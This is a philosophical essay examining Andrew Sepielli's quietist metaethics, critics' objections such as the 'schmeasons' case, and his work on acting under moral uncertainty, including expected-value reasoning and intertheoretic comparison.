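Even if no truthy values are at stake, Sepielli doesn't think we can go either way about utilitarianism as the hikers can about the squirrel. Moral beliefs influence what we do and why, so holding the right ones can lead us to do the right things for the right reasons. He calls this specifically ethical value. It gives us reason to prefer views that recommend kindness to views that recommend cruelty, to think carefully about ethics, and not to give up all moral beliefs.

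He then constructs a kind of truth out of this value. His basic idea in the précis is that a belief formed in normative ethics is true if an otherwise ideal adviser who held it would advise you to do all and only right actions. Suppose it is right to break a promise in order to save a life. An otherwise ideal adviser who believed that breaking a promise is always wrong would tell you to let the person die, so her belief isn't true. Sepielli holds that some moral beliefs are true in this sense, and objectively so, because what is right doesn't depend on what anyone approves of.

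Stated this briefly, the test covers only actions. Two theories that recommended the same actions would both pass, even if they contradicted each other about why those actions are right. Sepielli counts acting for the right reasons as part of specifically ethical value, so he could presumably add a condition about the adviser's reasons.

### Is the argument circular?

The adviser test uses the notion of right action to say when beliefs about right action are true. The case for keeping metaphysics out of ethics also rests on claims about value. Someone who wonders how there can be values in a world of particles and organisms will feel that Sepielli has assumed what he was supposed to explain.

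Sepielli largely accepts the charge that his argument begs the question. When Marshall raises it in the interview, he replies, "I think my argument is basically question-begging". But he thinks everyone ends up in this position or a worse one. A realist who defends ethics with a theory of reference will have to explain how the word "reference" refers, and one who relies on a theory of truth will have to show that the theory is true. At some point the realist must either use the theory to support itself or have nothing to say. Sepielli thinks it is better to beg the question, as long as the result is a unified explanation that leaves no mysteries.

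He gets the unity from pragmatism, by which he means ultimately guiding all of one's beliefs by the value of holding them. The rival method, representationalism, is to guide them ultimately by whether they are accurate. A pragmatist accepts a theory in physics because of its truthy value and a theory in ethics because of its specifically ethical value, so ethics gets the same kind of support as everything else. On this view, value is part of the explanation rather than an odd item that the rest of our theory has to explain.

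Sepielli says that a pragmatist and a representationalist needn't disagree about any proposition, since they differ only in how they conduct inquiry. He adds that the pragmatist needn't think about value every time she forms a belief, since value may come to mind only in rare moments of reflection. He suspects that many philosophers are already pragmatists without admitting it, and he sees signs of this in phrases such as "truth *in the sense that matters*" and "*worth wanting*" (as in "free will worth wanting"). His earlier *Pragmatism and Metaethics* describes a more radical pragmatism, inspired by John Dewey, that stops treating correctness as the main question about a belief and sees beliefs as tools that compete with any others. The book's pragmatism also puts value first, but he uses it to defend the claim that some moral beliefs are true.

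This is a reasonable answer to the charge that quietists make a special exception for ethics. It is less convincing to people who find value itself mysterious, because they may conclude that pragmatism makes physics mysterious too. Sepielli discusses this objection in the book, and says in the introduction that explanations have to stop somewhere and that the aim is to leave as little unexplained as possible. The choice between the two methods therefore seems to depend on whether it is better for explanations to stop at values or at facts.

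### Moral knowledge

Pragmatism also shapes his answer to debunking arguments. According to these arguments, we aren't justified in holding our moral views if morality is independent of our attitudes, because evolution and social history explain those views and their truth plays no part in the explanation. Some realists reply that moral truth does help explain our beliefs, but Sepielli has never seen a convincing case for this.

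Sepielli himself replies that whether we need such an explanation depends on what has to be the case for a belief to be true. For there to be socks in the drawer, the world has to be arranged in a certain way, and we can't know about that arrangement unless it has some causal connection to our thoughts. But he holds that the truth of "harming the innocent is wrong" doesn't require anything else, whether an arrangement of matter or a non-natural property, so we don't need a causal connection to anything else to know it.

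Stephen Downes objects that Sepielli's pragmatist account of morality "seems to reduce to some sort of a priori knowledge", or knowledge that doesn't rest on experience, which he finds even less plausible than giving morality a foundation. Sepielli would probably deny that moral knowledge needs any special faculty. He thinks that who is good at making moral judgments is itself a moral question, which we answer by looking at things like empathy and the ability to think abstractly. He admits that this will sometimes beg the question against people who disagree.

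### Reasons and "schmeasons"

Enoch and McPherson each press a version of a different objection. They grant that the quietist can account for reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, but argue that this isn't enough for objectivity. Enoch imagines a community whose members deliberate with "counter-reasons". When they judge that there is a counter-reason to do something, they tend to do it and to criticise people who don't. But they think it obvious that an act's causing the agent pain is a counter-reason *for* doing it. McPherson uses "schmeasons" instead, stipulating that a person has schmeason to do something just to the extent that it will increase net suffering. In *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, he argues that the quietist can't explain the contrast between the correct normative system and alternatives like this one.

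The quietist can say that we have more reason to follow reasons than schmeasons, but the other community can say that it has more schmeason to follow schmeasons. Enoch thinks he can escape the problem because, on his metaphysics, counter-reasons don't exist. McPherson suggests that only reasons correspond to a robustly normative property. The quietist can't appeal to either claim. Sepielli accepts that ethics isn't objective if both standards exist and conflict, and nothing outside them favours reasons.

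Sepielli's reply in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity* (2021) depends on how much a person has to believe to use a concept at all. For example, anyone who uses the concept of the best basketball play must treat winning basketball games as relevant. Sepielli calls a concept "completely thin" if it has no such built-in connections to non-evaluative beliefs, though it may still have them to motivation and emotion. The concept of what one ought to do, all things considered, seems to be completely thin.

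Suppose that "reason" and "schmeason" are both completely thin. To be a genuine alternative to "reason", "schmeason" must play the same part in motivating people, and nothing else is left to distinguish the two. Sepielli would then work out what he has schmeason to do by ordinary moral reasoning and get the same answer as for reasons, so the two standards can't conflict. People who think they have schmeasons to cause pain are wrong, like people with a false theory of reasons, even though they all use the word that way.

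If "schmeason" is instead thicker, perhaps because nobody can use it without counting suffering in an act's favour, the two standards can conflict, but Sepielli argues that reasons have more authority. The best basketball play is sometimes not what a player ought to do, and that doesn't make us worry about the objectivity of ethics. In his view, "ought" has more authority because it leaves everything open to consideration, whereas someone who follows a thicker standard is guided by the restrictions in a concept as well as by the world. This argument may look like an appeal to the theory of meaning, which quietists are supposed to avoid. Sepielli answers that facts about concepts can matter directly to how authoritative a standard is, as pain matters directly to whether an act is wrong. He objects only to arguments that reach a moral conclusion by way of what makes moral claims true. If a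 critic then invents "schmauthority", Sepielli gives the same two answers.

The two concepts might also be equally thick, with no ethical concept being completely thin. Sepielli concedes that the quietist couldn't secure objectivity in that case. But he thinks that case is implausible, because we could stipulate a completely thin concept. He adds that McPherson's solution also rests on an assumption, since it fails if no property is robustly normative.

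A critic might still object that each community can condemn the other with equal legitimacy. The objection seems strongest where both concepts are completely thin. Sepielli uses his own moral views to conclude that reasons and schmeasons coincide. Members of the other community could use theirs to reach the same conclusion, and then say that we are wrong about what we have reason to do. The two communities would then disagree about one standard instead of using two conflicting ones, but each would support its position in the same way.

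Sepielli could deny that the two sides are equally legitimate, because legitimacy is an evaluative matter and he thinks people who recommend causing pain have bad values. This is consistent, although the other community can say the equivalent about him. Opening the drawer can settle a disagreement about socks, but on his account nothing like that can settle a superficial dispute. He therefore has to maintain that one side can be objectively right even if it could never show this without relying on its own moral views. Enoch and McPherson want objectivity to involve more than that, and the schmeasons case alone doesn't settle whether it must.

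### Reception of the book and the paper

The book has received more attention than the paper. Kalf (2023) reviewed it in *Ethics*, and *Analysis* published a symposium on it in 2024. Matt Bedke, Shamik Dasgupta and Sarah McGrath contributed commentaries, and PhilPeople lists an eleven-page reply by Sepielli to all three.

Nobody seems to have published an article devoted to answering the 2016 paper. Objections to the book don't automatically apply to the paper, since a neutral realist offers an explanation from outside ethics. But the schmeasons case looks difficult for the neutral realist too. Members of Enoch's community could act on their judgments about counter-reasons as successfully as we act on ours, so an account based on successful action wouldn't favour either side. If she relied on emotions instead, she would have to show that our distress at someone's pain is accurate and that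 their approval of it isn't.

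## What does this mean for acting under moral uncertainty?

Sepielli is better known for his work on moral uncertainty than for his metaethics. People are often unsure what morality requires even when they know all the relevant facts, and they still have to act. He defends moral uncertaintism, the view that we should treat this kind of doubt much as we treat doubt about facts. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* (2018), he imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years. A million-dollar device could deflect it, but only if we build it now. We should obviously build it, even though we would almost certainly be wasting the money. Sepielli thinks we may likewise have to act on a moral claim that is probably false, because so much is at stake if it is true.

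The 2016 paper on neutral realism doesn't discuss moral uncertainty, and Sepielli rarely connects his work on the two topics. Readers have to work out most of the links themselves.

### Weighing one moral view against another

In his dissertation, Sepielli (2010) recommends the action with the highest expected value. He argues that simply doing whatever is most likely to be right ignores how serious a mistake might be. In *What to do when you don't know what to do*, Sepielli (2009) calculates an action's expected value by multiplying the probability of each moral view by the action's value if that view is true, and adding up the results.

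His main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy factory-farmed meat. She is sure that buying it does a little good, because it slightly raises farm workers' wages, but she suspects that mistreating animals is morally equivalent to mistreating humans. So she is divided between a "wages view", on which buying the meat is slightly better than buying an alternative, and a "cruelty view", on which buying it is like paying for people to be treated with great cruelty.

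Sepielli doesn't attach numbers to the case, but some invented ones show how the method works. Suppose she has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.8 in the wages view, on which buying the meat is better by 1, and a credence of 0.2 in the cruelty view, on which it is worse by 50. The expected difference between buying the meat and buying the alternative is:

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −50) = −9.2

She should buy the alternative, even though she thinks it is probably the slightly worse choice.

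This result depends on measuring the 50 and the 1 on the same scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, explain that some moral theories fix only the ratios between differences in value. If a set of numbers represents such a theory, we can multiply them all by any positive number, and add any constant, and they will represent it equally well. So we could divide all the cruelty view's numbers by 100 without changing anything that a person who was certain of that view would do. But the gap of 50 would become 0.5, and the expected difference would be:

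(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −0.5) = +0.7

Now she should buy the meat. To choose between the two answers, she needs an intertheoretic comparison, which is a comparison of how much is at stake according to different moral theories.

### Sepielli's two attempts at a common scale

Ted Lockhart proposed making these comparisons by treating the best available option as equally right on every theory, and doing the same for the worst, except where a theory ranks all the options equally. When there are only two options, this makes the stakes equal, so the shopper would follow the more probable view and buy the meat. Lockhart presented the rule as a way to treat theories fairly. Sepielli replies that theories can't be treated fairly or unfairly, and that the rule imposes a comparison without establishing how the stakes really compare.

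In 2009 Sepielli tried to base the comparison on what the theories share. The shopper is confident that raising workers' wages harmlessly is better than buying the alternative, which is better than paying for cruelty to people. She also thinks the gap between the top two is much smaller than the gap between the bottom two, say 1 against 50. Her two views differ only about where buying the meat ranks. It is as good as raising wages on the wages view and as bad as paying for cruelty to people on the cruelty view. Sepielli thought the shared ranking of the other three actions could serve as the common scale.

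He now accepts Toby Ord and Brian Hedden's objection that two theories can agree that one gap is fifty times another without agreeing about the size of either. On the cruelty view, the gaps might be 0.01 and 0.5. The method can also lead to contradictions. Suppose two theories rank five actions, A to E. On one theory the gaps between neighbouring actions are 1, 1, 10 and 10, and on the other they are 10, 10, 1 and 1. Both theories imply that A is as far from B as B is from C, and that C is as far from D as D is from E. If we use the first agreement to set the scale, we have to divide the second theory's numbers by 10, but if we use the other agreement, we have to multiply them by 10.

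Jacob Ross suggested relying on the values behind a shared ranking, such as pain and equality. Sepielli thinks this is an improvement but that the same objection applies, since theories that share values can still differ in scale.

Sepielli later proposes that the comparison may already be part of what an uncertain person has in mind. He imagines a student who learns about factory farming and comes to think that it might be as bad as cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be very bad, not that cruelty to humans might be less bad than she thought. She would have to conclude the latter if the cruelty view's numbers were a hundred times smaller. So she is unsure between particular versions of the two theories, which are already comparable because cruelty to humans is equally bad on both. Sepielli thinks we overlook this because comparisons between theories make no difference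 to anyone who is certain of one theory.

This seems right about the student, but someone else could have the unusual versions in mind, and the proposal would then allow that person to buy the meat. Sepielli could reply that those versions are implausible and deserve little probability. In that case, the size of the stakes becomes another moral question that people can be unsure about.

### Confidence and importance

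Sepielli's method requires that a person's confidence in a moral view can vary separately from how much she thinks is at stake. The shopper has little confidence that she would be doing something terrible, while another person might be certain that he was doing something slightly wrong. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that non-cognitivists can't separate the two. If thinking an act wrong is being against it, then only the strength of the opposition can vary, and that strength could represent confidence or importance but not both.

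In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) defends non-cognitivists against Smith. He draws on Mark Schroeder's analysis of moral judgment as one attitude directed at another, on which to think murder wrong is to be *for blaming* for murder. Schroeder added the second attitude to solve the expressivists' problem with negation, and Sepielli uses it to separate Smith's two quantities. Bykvist and Olson (2012) illustrate his reply with two cases in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*. A person who is strongly for weakly blaming people who don't pay their taxes is confident that not paying is a minor wrong. A person who is weakly for strongly blaming people who eat factory-farmed chicken suspects that eating it is a major wrong. Sepielli argues that any non-cognitivist theory with enough structure to explain the logic of moral sentences can also answer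 Smith.

Bykvist and Olson object that someone who becomes depressed may be less *for* praising charity work without being any less certain that it is right. Similarly, if a demon threatened a man's family unless he was for praising an act, the threat would give him a reason to be for praising it but no reason to think it right. They also criticise how Sepielli sets a maximum for the attitude, which he needs because certainty has an upper limit and desire doesn't seem to. On his proposal, everyone is fully for the outcome that one either blames or doesn't blame for a given act. A person who is strongly but not fully for blaming must then be even more in favour of that outcome, although it is bound to happen anyway.

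*Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi-objective story* (2022) concedes that non-cognitivists do not yet have a completely satisfactory account of moral uncertainty, and proposes an approach modelled on decisions with several objectives. In *Attitudinal ambivalence*, conflicting attitudes towards the same thing play the role of moral doubt.

A neutral realist doesn't need these devices, because she thinks moral judgments are beliefs. The shopper's confidence is her degree of belief, and the seriousness of the wrong is part of what she believes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make this point about cognitivists in general in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book, and it applies equally to Sepielli's 2022 quietism. In his interview with Marshall, Sepielli says that he avoids several standard problems for expressivism because he treats ethical judgments as ordinary beliefs.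 He doesn't mention Smith's problem, but the same reasoning covers it.

The quietist may still have to say what a degree of moral belief consists in. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that there are socks in a drawer will be fairly surprised to find it empty. But on the book's account, a fundamental moral belief affects actions and feelings, not expectations. If the shopper is mildly reluctant to buy the meat, she might have a little confidence that buying it is gravely wrong, or be certain that it is slightly wrong. Her other reasoning could show which it is. If she has a little confidence that it is gravely wrong, a good argument that animals matter as much as people should make her far more reluctant.

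### Where do the probabilities come from?

So far the 0.2 has described the shopper's state of mind. Sepielli thinks what she ought to do depends on something less personal. Otherwise, a Nazi very confident in his moral views could use his confidence as an excuse. Elizabeth Harman, a critic who coined the name "moral uncertaintism", describes a father who begins to suspect that driving is inconsistent with the proper role of women and refuses to teach his daughter to drive. If his own confidence counts, he is in a sense right to refuse.

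Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the relevant probabilities are epistemic, meaning the ones people mention when they *express* their confidence instead of reporting it. "I am 70 per cent confident that she will win the election" reports a state of mind, and it is true if the speaker is in that state. "There is a 70 per cent chance that she will win" expresses the same confidence, but having the confidence doesn't make it true. Sepielli adds that people normally guide their actions by thoughts about the world, not about their own beliefs. In the father's case, he puts the epistemic probability at "zero or thereabouts", because he thinks morality is about things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's proper role.

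It is harder to say why any basic moral claim should have a probability between 0 and 1. Relative to all the facts, every truth has a probability of 1 and every falsehood a probability of 0. We get a probability of one half for a coin toss by leaving out facts that we can't know, such as the future and the coin's microscopic structure. But basic moral truths aren't hidden from us in either of these ways. If we can know them all just by thinking, they all seem equally available.

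In the 2018 essay, Sepielli says that to answer this question we need an account of how people gain moral knowledge, which would show why some moral truths are harder to reach than others. He doesn't provide one, but he gives an example of what it should explain. Some philosophers think it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save others because it is worse to intend harm than to foresee it. If that principle is false, it becomes more likely that we ought to push him, but not certain, since there might be some other reason not to.

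His quietism affects what such an account could look like. He tells Marshall that the quietist settles questions about moral knowledge within normative ethics. The quietist can say which ways of thinking lead to moral knowledge, but not that they do so by putting us in touch with moral properties. Sepielli doesn't apply this to probabilities, but if we do, the probability of the cruelty view becomes partly a moral question. His treatment of the father already fits this, since it relies on his own view of what morality is about. A neutral realist could also look outside ethics, to whatever makes moral beliefs accurate.

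The difficulty for the quietist is that people who are unsure about morality may then also be unsure about the probabilities. Sepielli already accepts that people can be similarly uncertain about the rules for acting under moral uncertainty, and about the rules for handling that further uncertainty, and that they may sometimes have to take an unguided "leap of faith". But he expects the different rules often to recommend the same action. The shopper's case shows how different probabilities could also recommend the same action. On the original numbers, buying the meat is worse whenever the probability of the cruelty view is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, so she can be very unsure of the probability and still know what to do. On the rescaled numbers, buying it is worse only if the probability is above two-thirds.

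### What is the shopper unsure about?

People who are unsure about the asteroid don't know which of two ways the world is. But the shopper knows all about the farm and the workers' wages, and on the book's account, neither of her moral views would change what she expects to see. In this respect she is like the hikers arguing about the squirrel, and nobody would pay to insure against being wrong in that argument.

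The book's adviser test for moral truth suggests that she is unsure which of her views would lead an otherwise ideal adviser to recommend the right actions. This seems to amount to not knowing which actions are right. Sepielli would probably accept this, since he denies that moral truth requires anything else to be the case. On this view, it makes sense for the shopper to hedge because she might do something terrible, while the hikers have nothing to lose.

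Brian Weatherson would object to her motive. He argues that a person who hedges in this way must be motivated by morality as such, rather than by the things that make actions right or wrong. This would be awkward for the book, because specifically ethical value includes acting for the right reasons. Sepielli had already replied in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, also from 2016, that someone who thinks an animal's suffering might matter can be moved by the suffering itself, though less strongly than if she were certain.

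The book has a section titled "What If I'm Wrong?", which Sepielli describes in the introduction as being about whether superficial ethical disputes do offer representational value. That is a doubt about his metaethics, not about whether to buy the meat. If he were wrong in this way, the shopper would have one more thing to be unsure about, and she still wouldn't know how to compare the 1 with the 50.

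Quietism doesn't seem to provide that comparison either. A quietist can't appeal to a property of wrongness that comes in the same units whichever theory is true. She might try to measure what would be lost by holding each view if it were false, but this is a loss of specifically ethical value, and the wages view and the cruelty view imply different amounts. Sepielli's later proposal suits her better, because the thought that cruelty to humans is equally bad either way is a moral judgment and needs no support from outside ethics. But the proposal helps only when the rival views share such a judgment. Sepielli grants that in many cases comparisons seem impossible or too rough to be useful, and a choice between utilitarianism and a theory on which promises are sacred may well be one of those cases.

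For neutral realists, the answer depends on which account of accuracy they adopt. If accuracy is a matter of successful action, both of the shopper's views may serve her equally well, and it is unclear what her 0.8 and 0.2 would measure. The account based on emotions looks more promising. Horror comes in degrees, and suppose there were a fact about how much horror at a factory farm would be accurate. She could then be unsure about that fact, and the same scale might measure what is at stake on both views. But Sepielli would first need the theory of accurate emotion that the 2016 paper leaves out.
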